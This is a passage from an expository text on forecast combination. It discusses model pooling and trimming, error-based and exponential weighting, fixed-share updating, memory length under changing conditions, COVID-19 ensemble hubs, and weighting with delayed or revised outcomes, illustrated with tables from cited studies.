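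Kourentzes and colleagues tested pooling with 30 exponential smoothing models on 2,426 series. They set the weights using 36 periods of rolling forecasts and tested them on the next 36. The table gives errors relative to a single model chosen by AICc, a criterion that rewards a close fit but penalises extra parameters. The first four columns use MAE.

| Forecast | M3 monthly | Inventories | Manufacturer | Supermarket | All series, MAE | All series, RMSE |
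|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model with smallest validation MSE | 0.991 | 1.016 | 1.009 | 1.019 | 1.006 | 1.004 |
| Equal average of all 30 | 1.033 | 1.077 | 1.019 | 1.041 | 1.040 | 1.034 |
| Reciprocal MSE, all 30 | 0.955 | 1.020 | 1.002 | 1.021 | 0.991 | 0.987 |
| Reciprocal MSE, best quarter | 0.966 | 0.991 | 1.002 | 0.994 | 0.983 | 0.981 |
| Reciprocal MSE, forecast islands | 0.967 | 0.994 | 0.998 | 1.005 | 0.987 | 0.985 |

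On inventories and supermarket sales, combining all 30 models with reciprocal weights was less accurate than using the single model chosen by AICc. Combining only the best quarter of the models was slightly more accurate than the single model on both datasets. On the M3 series, however, removing models raised the MAE by about 1%. Forecast islands did slightly worse overall than keeping the best quarter, but they don't require the analyst to pick a cut-off in advance.

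Kourentzes and colleagues also tried weights proportional to exp(−½ × AICc), which fall exponentially as AICc gets worse. With these weights, pooling made almost no difference, because the weak models already had weights close to zero.

Pooling and weighting interact in the same way for Fracarolli and Riezler's original 14 models. The table shows how much MSE fell on average, compared with the selected single model, when the researchers kept only the best few models for each measurement.

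| Weights | Best 1 | Best 3 | Best 5 | All 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 3.8% | 6.3% | 7.0% | 4.8% |
| Reciprocal rank | 3.8% | 6.5% | 7.2% | 7.9% |

Removing the nine weakest models improved the equal-weight combination but worsened the one weighted by reciprocal ranks, which already gave those models little weight. Choosing a single model for each measurement gave the smallest improvement, because the lowest of 14 noisy error estimates is often low by chance.

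*Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall* (2025) found a different pattern for financial risk forecasts. Cutting the pool from 27 methods to 14 or 6 made the simple average slightly worse, but the performance-based weights did best with the smaller pools. The methods removed first included some that closely resembled more accurate ones. Removing such near-duplicates loses little information, and error-based weights can't correct for them.

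### Weak forecasters that help

Removing forecasters based on their individual errors can also discard the one that most improves the combination. *modelimportance* (Kim, Shandross and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how much removing one model changes the combination's accuracy.

Suppose three forecasters are unbiased. Two have an RMSE of 1 each, and their errors have a correlation of 0.95. The third has an RMSE of 1.3, and its errors have a correlation of 0.3 with those of each of the other two.

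| Equal average of | MSE |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.79 |
| The two accurate forecasters | 0.98 |
| One accurate forecaster and the weak one | 0.87 |

Dropping the weak forecaster raises the MSE more than twice as much as dropping one of the accurate ones, even though a ranking by individual accuracy would remove the weak one first. *Beyond forecast leaderboards* (2024) shows mathematically that a model's contribution depends on both its own accuracy and how its forecasts interact with the others'.

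Real pools contain such forecasters. In the Nordic electricity study by Adeli Sadabad and colleagues, adding the weakest model, VARX, to the best one lowered the RMSE by 4%. Among the intensive-care models, repeating a patient's last measured value had an MSE 26% higher than the best network's on the eICU database. But its errors were less correlated with the networks' errors than most other models' errors were, and Fracarolli and Riezler's fitted weight for it was 29% of the total for lactate, the largest of any model.

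Adding a model whose forecasts differ from the others can still make a combination less accurate. Wang, Kang and Li (2022), in *Another look at forecast trimming for combinations*, averaged up to 15 exponential smoothing models with equal weights on 103,826 series from three forecasting competitions. Removing the least accurate models lowered the MASE from 1.570 to 1.519. Keeping the models whose forecasts differed most raised it to 1.749, because very poor forecasts also tend to be very different from the rest.

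Their own method first removes models with erratic errors. It then repeatedly drops the model whose removal most reduces the validation MSE of the equally weighted average, and stops when the improvement falls below 5%. This method considers both accuracy and disagreement, but its MASE of 1.518 nearly matched that of the accuracy-only rule. All the models came from one family, so there may have been little useful disagreement to preserve. On the M3 series, as in the study by Kourentzes and colleagues, removing models by accuracy made the forecasts slightly worse.

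A weak forecaster that adds no information to the others is usually safe to drop. In *Forecast combination under temporal constraints* (2026), a study of day-ahead electricity prices, removing a regression called ARX from a pool of four models had a negligible effect. Removing the strongest model, MITRA, reduced accuracy the most, but the remaining three combined were still about as accurate as MITRA alone in Germany and more accurate in Spain.

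### Average accuracy and protection against a bad choice

A combination may have been the right choice in advance even if it was less accurate than the model that turned out to be best. Suppose an analyst uses models P and Q to forecast three series measured in the same units. For each series, the table shows which model had the smaller validation error and the test-period RMSEs.

| | Selected in advance | P | Q | Equal average | Selected model | Best model in hindsight |
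|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series 1 | P | 8 | 12 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Series 2 | P | 16 | 9 | 11 | 16 | 9 |
| Series 3 | Q | 9 | 12 | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| Average | | 11 | 11 | 10 | 12 | 8.7 |
| Largest | | 16 | 12 | 11 | 16 | 9 |

The equal average has a higher RMSE than the best model in hindsight on every series. Yet its average RMSE is 17% lower than that of the selected models, and also lower than that of P or Q used throughout. Combining raised the RMSE by 1 on series 1, where the selection was right, and lowered it by 5 on series 2, where the selection was badly wrong.

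Combining can protect against a very bad forecast even when it doesn't improve average accuracy. If P's RMSE on series 2 had been 13 and the analyst had correctly selected P for series 3, the selected models' mean RMSE would have been 10. The equal average would have had the same mean, but its worst RMSE would have been its unchanged 11 on series 2, compared with 13 for the selected models. Someone who loses much more from one very bad forecast than from several mediocre ones should still prefer the equal average. If the validation errors nearly always identify the right model, there is little to protect against, and combining may only add error.

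Despite its poor weights, the Jiangsu combination protected against choosing a poor single model. An analyst who picked the model with the smallest fitting error in 2023 would have chosen the random forest. The combination's RMSE was 41% lower than the random forest's, and its MAE was 49% lower.

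## Changing conditions and late outcomes

The Jiangsu weights came from years with few cases, but the test years had many more. Error-based weights rely on forecasters who did well continuing to do well, and a new virus variant or a lockdown can end that. Discounting old errors faster can help, but it leaves fewer errors to average, so chance has more influence on the weights. Late outcomes make it harder to keep the weights current, because even the newest errors come from forecasts made some time ago.

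### How quickly to forget

Suppose forecaster F misses by 1 in each of the first 20 periods and by 2 in every later period, while forecaster G does the reverse. The table shows the weight on G just before the switch and at several later dates. The exponential weights use squared errors and η = 0.1.

| Weights | Before the swap | 5 periods later | 10 later | 20 later | 40 later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
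| Reciprocal MSE, whole record | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Reciprocal MSE, last 20 errors | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Reciprocal MSE, last 5 errors | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Exponential, no discounting | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Exponential, discount factor 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Without discounting, G has to make up F's whole lead before the exponential weights become equal. After 20 periods that lead is 60 units of squared error, and G recovers 3 per period. If F had led for 200 periods, G would need another 200 to catch up. With a discount factor of 0.9, the lead can never exceed 30, and G catches up in six periods.

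The five-error window looks best here only because the errors are perfectly steady. With noisy errors, a window this short would often favour a forecaster that was merely lucky.

### Fixed-share updating

Exponential weights can also recover faster if no weight ever gets close to zero. Herbster and Warmuth (1998) proposed a way to do this called fixed-share updating, which returns a little weight to every forecaster in each period. A common version has two steps:

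1. Multiply each weight by exp(−η × loss) and rescale, as usual. Call the results vᵢ.
2. Set the new weights to wᵢ = (1 − α)vᵢ + α/N, where α is a small number.

With two forecasters and α = 0.02, each always keeps a weight of at least 0.01. In the example above, with η at 0.1, G would have a weight of 0.04 before the swap, 0.22 five periods later, 0.57 after ten and 0.93 after 20. It overtakes F in about half the time it takes under the undiscounted rule. The drawback is that the combination keeps about 4% of its weight on the worse forecaster, however long the other one leads.

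The regret proof for exponential weights carries over with a small change. The benchmark is now a sequence of forecasters that may switch m times in T periods. Each switch adds at most ln(N/α) to the bound, because the new leader starts with a weight of at least α/N, and each period without a switch adds at most ln(1/(1 − α)). For squared error on a scale from 0 to 1, this gives

regret ≤ (1/η) × [ln N + m ln(N/α) + (T − 1 − m) ln(1/(1 − α))]

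With ten forecasters, 1,000 periods, five switches, η = ½ and α = 0.005, the bound is about 91, compared with 4.6 when the benchmark can't switch. A good α is roughly the share of periods in which the best forecaster changes, and the analyst has to guess that share.

### Zhao's simulations

*The Robustness of Forecast Combination in Unstable Environments* (Zhao, 2015) compared several rules on simulated data, where the changes are known exactly. Each run had 300 periods and either 5 or 30 forecasters. Every forecast error was the sum of a shock common to all forecasters (with a variance of 1) and an independent individual part. In the cases below, Zhao drew the variance of each individual part at random between 0.1 and 6.5, then redrew it once or three times during the run.

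One of the rules, from Sancetta (2010), is related to fixed share. It uses exponential weights with the gradient trick and raises any weight below 0.5/N to 0.5/N. The table gives each rule's MSE relative to that of the equal average.

| Weights | One change, 5 forecasters | One change, 30 | Three changes, 5 | Three changes, 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal MSE, last 60 errors | −8.9% | −2.9% | −5.0% | −1.6% |
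| Reciprocal MSE, last 24 errors | −8.8% | −2.9% | −7.0% | −2.4% |
| Exponential with a floor | −5.8% | +3.8% | −3.2% | +3.5% |
| AFTER (squared error) | +78% | +88% | +109% | +156% |

The window length made no difference with one change in conditions, but the shorter window was better with three. The longer window was sometimes better, too. In one case, half the forecasters started out good and half poor, and the groups gradually traded places. With five forecasters, reciprocal weights had an MSE 0.5% below the equal average's with the long window and 1.1% above it with the short one.

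AFTER's very poor results are partly due to the simulation's design, which put any rule that favours one forecaster at a disadvantage. The individual errors are independent, so averaging removes much of them. We calculate that using only the most accurate forecaster, even if it were always known, would have given an MSE about 31% above the equal average's with five forecasters and 18% above it with 30. The rest of AFTER's loss comes from favouring the wrong forecaster, and the changes made this worse. Shortening the window for estimating error sizes hardly helped, since AFTER also carries its old weights forward.

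Zhao therefore suggests resetting AFTER's weights to be equal from time to time, or after an obvious break. For the Survey of Professional Forecasters, Zhao grouped forecasters with similar past errors into five groups, averaged the forecasts within each group, and then combined the averages, resetting the weights every five years. In the data from 2000 on, AFTER's MSE one quarter ahead was lower than the equal average's for all four variables, by 2% for GDP growth and 42% for consumer price inflation. Two to four quarters ahead, it was higher in seven of twelve cases. Leaving out the grouping raised the combinations' MSE by 9% on average, so some of the gain came from the grouping.

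### Several memory lengths at once

An analyst can also avoid choosing a single memory length by combining forecasts made with several. *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation* (Wang, Goude and Yao, 2026) applies this approach to daily electricity use in France before and after the first COVID-19 lockdown.

Seven models were trained on data from 2012 to 2018 and not refitted. Sixteen regressions then estimated electricity use from the seven forecasts plus a constant. One regression weighted all past errors equally, and the other 15 discounted them at different rates, with memories from 20 to 5,000 days. (A discount factor of γ corresponds to a memory of about 1/(1 − γ) periods.) The regression coefficients could be negative and did not have to sum to one, so the regressions could correct a bias that all seven models shared.

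Finally, they used MLpol, one of the online algorithms in the French temperature study, to combine the seven original forecasts with those from the 16 regressions. MLpol gives weight only to forecasts that would, on balance, have brought earlier combinations closer to the outcome. The table gives RMSE in megawatts.

| Forecast | Before lockdown (441 days) | Lockdown (56 days) | After (249 days) | All 746 days |
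|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best original model in hindsight | 947 | 3,201 | 1,076 | 1,298 |
| Seven original models combined | 691 | 2,453 | 907 | 1,004 |
| Best single regression in hindsight | 658 | 1,168 | 585 | 688 |
| All 16 regressions combined | 654 | 1,074 | 584 | 673 |
| Regressions and original models combined | 623 | 1,086 | 579 | 656 |

The full combination's RMSE was 35% lower than that of the original models combined. Most of this gain came from a single regression with a memory of about 700 days, which lowered the RMSE by 32%. Adding the other memory lengths and the original forecasts lowered it by a further 5%. But the analyst could not have known in advance which memory length to choose. The best length was about 1,000 days for the period before the lockdown, 44 days during it and over 3,000 days afterwards.

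Wang and colleagues also show how the right memory length depends on the amount of change. Their bound on a regression's extra squared error has two main parts, one proportional to dT/h and the other to hP, where h is the memory length, d the number of coefficients, T the number of periods and P the total distance that the best coefficients move. The sum is smallest when h is proportional to √(dT/P), so if the best coefficients move four times as far, the memory should be half as long.

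All the methods used actual temperatures, whereas a grid operator would have only weather forecasts. The operator's errors would therefore be larger, and the gain might differ. The original models also went two years without refitting, which left more error for the regressions to correct. On two other datasets, where the original models' errors were much more strongly correlated, the method gained less than 0.5%.

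### Scoring epidemic forecasts

Epidemics are difficult for error-based weights because a model that extrapolates growth can rank first for weeks and then miss the peak badly.

Epidemic forecasters usually publish ranges as well as a single number, and score them with the weighted interval score (WIS). Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2022), in *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, give the formula. Take an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α. (This α has nothing to do with the one in fixed share.) Its interval score is

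IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the outcome to the interval, or zero if it lies inside)

With N such intervals and a median forecast m,

WIS = (|y − m| + α₁IS₁ + … + α_N IS_N) / (2N + 1)

Lower scores are better. Suppose the median forecast is 100 and the only interval is a 50% interval from 90 to 110. If the outcome is 105, the interval score is 20 and the WIS is (5 + 10)/3 = 5. If the outcome is 120, the interval score is 20 + 4 × 10 = 60 and the WIS is (20 + 30)/3 = 16.7. A wider interval, from 80 to 120, would have given a WIS of 8.3 and 13.3, which is worse when the median is nearly right and better when it is far off. If a forecaster gives only one number, the WIS equals the absolute error, so an average WIS is closer to MAE than to RMSE.

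### The COVID-19 hubs

During the pandemic, forecast hubs collected weekly forecasts from many teams in a common format and combined them. The German-Polish hub covered 15 models over twelve weeks in early 2021. One of its combinations weighted each model by the reciprocal of its average weighted interval score (WIS) on its last six evaluated forecasts.

For deaths, this combination's WIS was 2% to 6% lower than that of the equally weighted mean. For cases, the two differed by at most about 2%. The unweighted median beat the reciprocal weights on five of the eight targets (cases and deaths in two countries, one and two weeks ahead). The ranking also depended on the score. For Polish deaths, reciprocal weights had a lower WIS than the equally weighted mean but an MAE 6% to 14% higher.

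Bracher and colleagues found that the weights fluctuated a lot and suggest that the models' relative accuracy may have been too variable for such weights to help. For example, a model that extrapolated recent growth county by county was the only one to anticipate, in mid-February 2021, that German cases would soon rise again. Yet its average score for German cases was among the worst, partly because its ranges were far too narrow, and it had also predicted turning points that did not occur. A weight based on its past scores would have been small when its forecast was most useful.

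The European hub ran for longer and covered 32 countries. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023) compared weighted and unweighted means and medians over the year to March 2022. Each model's weight was the reciprocal of its relative WIS. The table shows scores relative to a forecast of no change.

| Target | Weighted mean | Unweighted mean | Weighted median | Unweighted median |
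|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, 1 week ahead | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Cases, 2 weeks | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Cases, 3 weeks | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Cases, 4 weeks | 1.07 | 1.12 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Deaths, 1 week ahead | 0.65 | 1.81 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Deaths, 2 weeks | 0.58 | 1.29 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Deaths, 3 weeks | 0.64 | 1.17 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Deaths, 4 weeks | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

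Weighting improved the mean forecast of deaths, probably because it reduced the influence of models that sometimes submitted wildly implausible numbers. Such numbers have little effect on the median, and the unweighted median did at least as well as the weighted one at every horizon. The hub had switched from the mean to the median in July 2021, after a few anomalous forecasts made its ranges extremely wide.

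### Adaptive weights on three US waves

*Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting* (Karami, Redondo Anton and colleagues, 2026) tested weights that adapt from day to day. The study combined ten models of daily US cases in three waves, using 10 to 80 days of data for fitting, and forecast 5 to 30 days ahead.

Their best-scoring method was EXP3, a version of exponential weights for problems where the forecaster sees only the result of the chosen option. Each day it picks one model at random, using the weights as probabilities, and raises that model's weight according to how well it did. Karami and colleagues knew every model's error on every day, so EXP3 discards information that ordinary exponential weights would use. They averaged each model's daily weights over the fitting period and used these averages to forecast in two ways, by taking a weighted average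 of the models or by drawing one model at random for each day in each of 300 simulated runs.

| Forecast | WIS | RMSE | Outcomes inside the 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal average | 25,381 | 41,220 | 76% |
| Reciprocal WIS | 24,915 | 40,029 | 76% |
| EXP3, weighted average | 24,773 | 41,817 | 82% |
| EXP3, random draws | 24,439 | 42,718 | 91% |
| Exponential smoothing alone | 25,152 | 37,794 | 53% |

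EXP3 with random draws had a WIS 1.9% lower than that of reciprocal weights, but an RMSE 6.7% higher. Its lower WIS seems to come from its wider ranges. Reciprocal weights beat the equal average on both scores, by 2% to 3%. Exponential smoothing, the best single model in hindsight, had the lowest RMSE.

A single model had the lowest WIS in nine of the twelve set-ups, including all six with only ten days of data, although nobody could have known in advance which model it would be. With so little data, Karami and colleagues based the weights on errors from the fitting period, which can favour flexible models, as it did in Jiangsu. They also used final case counts instead of the figures available at the time.

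### When outcomes arrive late

A forecast for h periods ahead can't be scored until h periods have passed, so the newest usable error at that horizon is at least h periods behind the newest forecast. This is why the German-Polish hub's six forecasts were three for one week ahead, two for two weeks and one for three weeks. No other forecasts from the last three rounds could be scored yet. If the horizon in the example of F and G were ten periods instead of one, each weight in the table would take effect nine periods later.

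Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026) applied this rule strictly in *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes*. They wanted to improve forecasts from models that the user can't retrain, without making any of them much worse. For each model they combined three forecasts: the original, a version with a fixed correction learned from old data, and a version whose correction kept learning from recent errors. They tested this on seven datasets with four models each, at a horizon of 96 steps. The table shows the change in MSE compared with the original forecast.

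| Forecast | Average change | Worst of 28 cases | Cases improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed correction alone | −2.2% | −0.1% | 28 |
| Equal average of the three | −1.5% | +9.1% | 24 |
| Exponential weights | −4.0% | +0.15% | 25 |

The largest gain from exponential weights was 11.5% in MSE, or about 6% in RMSE. Reciprocal weights performed between the other two schemes. On a slightly different set of forecasts, their worst loss was 2.8%, compared with 9.7% for the equal average, but their average gain was more than 1.5 percentage points smaller than that of exponential weights. The reciprocal weights stayed nearly equal in most cases because the three forecasts had errors of similar size. In one case, MSE fell by 1.3% while MAE rose by 1.8%.

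The delay does the most harm at the start, before any outcome has arrived. On exchange rates, the learning correction had an MSE 65% higher than one of the original models. When Kim and colleagues combined these two forecasts with equal starting weights, the correction kept half the weight for the first 96 steps, and the combination ended 5.8% worse than the original model. They solved this by first running the weighting rule on earlier held-out data and starting the test with the resulting weights. This method backfired at a horizon of 192 steps, where there was too little data to fit the correction properly. The starting weights usually gave more to the worse forecast, and the combination ended 23% worse.

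Late scores can also mislead if a forecaster changes quickly, because they measure an earlier version of it. When Kim and colleagues added a fourth, fast-learning correction, the combination did worse on one dataset than any of its four members. Slowing that correction's learning tenfold removed the problem. Fixed-share updating did not help in their tests. With a very small α it nearly matched ordinary exponential weights, and with α = 0.01 its average gain was 1.4 percentage points smaller.

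### When outcomes are revised

Some outcomes are published quickly and revised later. European grid operators publish electricity use within about an hour and a settled figure up to three months later. Kim and colleagues compared the two figures for seven zones, mostly whole countries, and found average differences from 0.6% in Hungary to 9.4% in Italy. They used their method to correct the operators' day-ahead forecasts, learning from either the early or the settled figures.

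| Learned from | Scored on | Average change in MSE | Worst zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional figure | Provisional figure | −13.7% | −0.1% (Belgium) |
| Provisional figure | Settled figure | −10.3% | +6.2% (Italy) |
| Settled figure, 30 days late | Settled figure | −26.2% | −6.5% (Belgium) |
| Settled figure, no delay (hypothetical) | Settled figure | −31.5% | −9.3% (Portugal) |

Learning the weights from the provisional figure improved forecasts of the settled figure in only four of the seven zones. A revision shifts every forecaster's error by the same amount, so it acts like a shared bias, which reweighting can't remove. Waiting 30 days for the settled figure worked much better than learning immediately from the provisional one in every zone except Hungary, where the two figures barely differ.

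If the revisions are predictable, a simpler remedy is to scale the forecasts. Kim and colleagues multiplied each operator's forecast by the past ratio of settled to provisional use for that hour of the day. This lowered the MSE by 82% in Italy, more than any combination did. In Denmark the ratio had drifted by three percentage points since the period used to estimate it, and the same adjustment raised the MSE by 66%.
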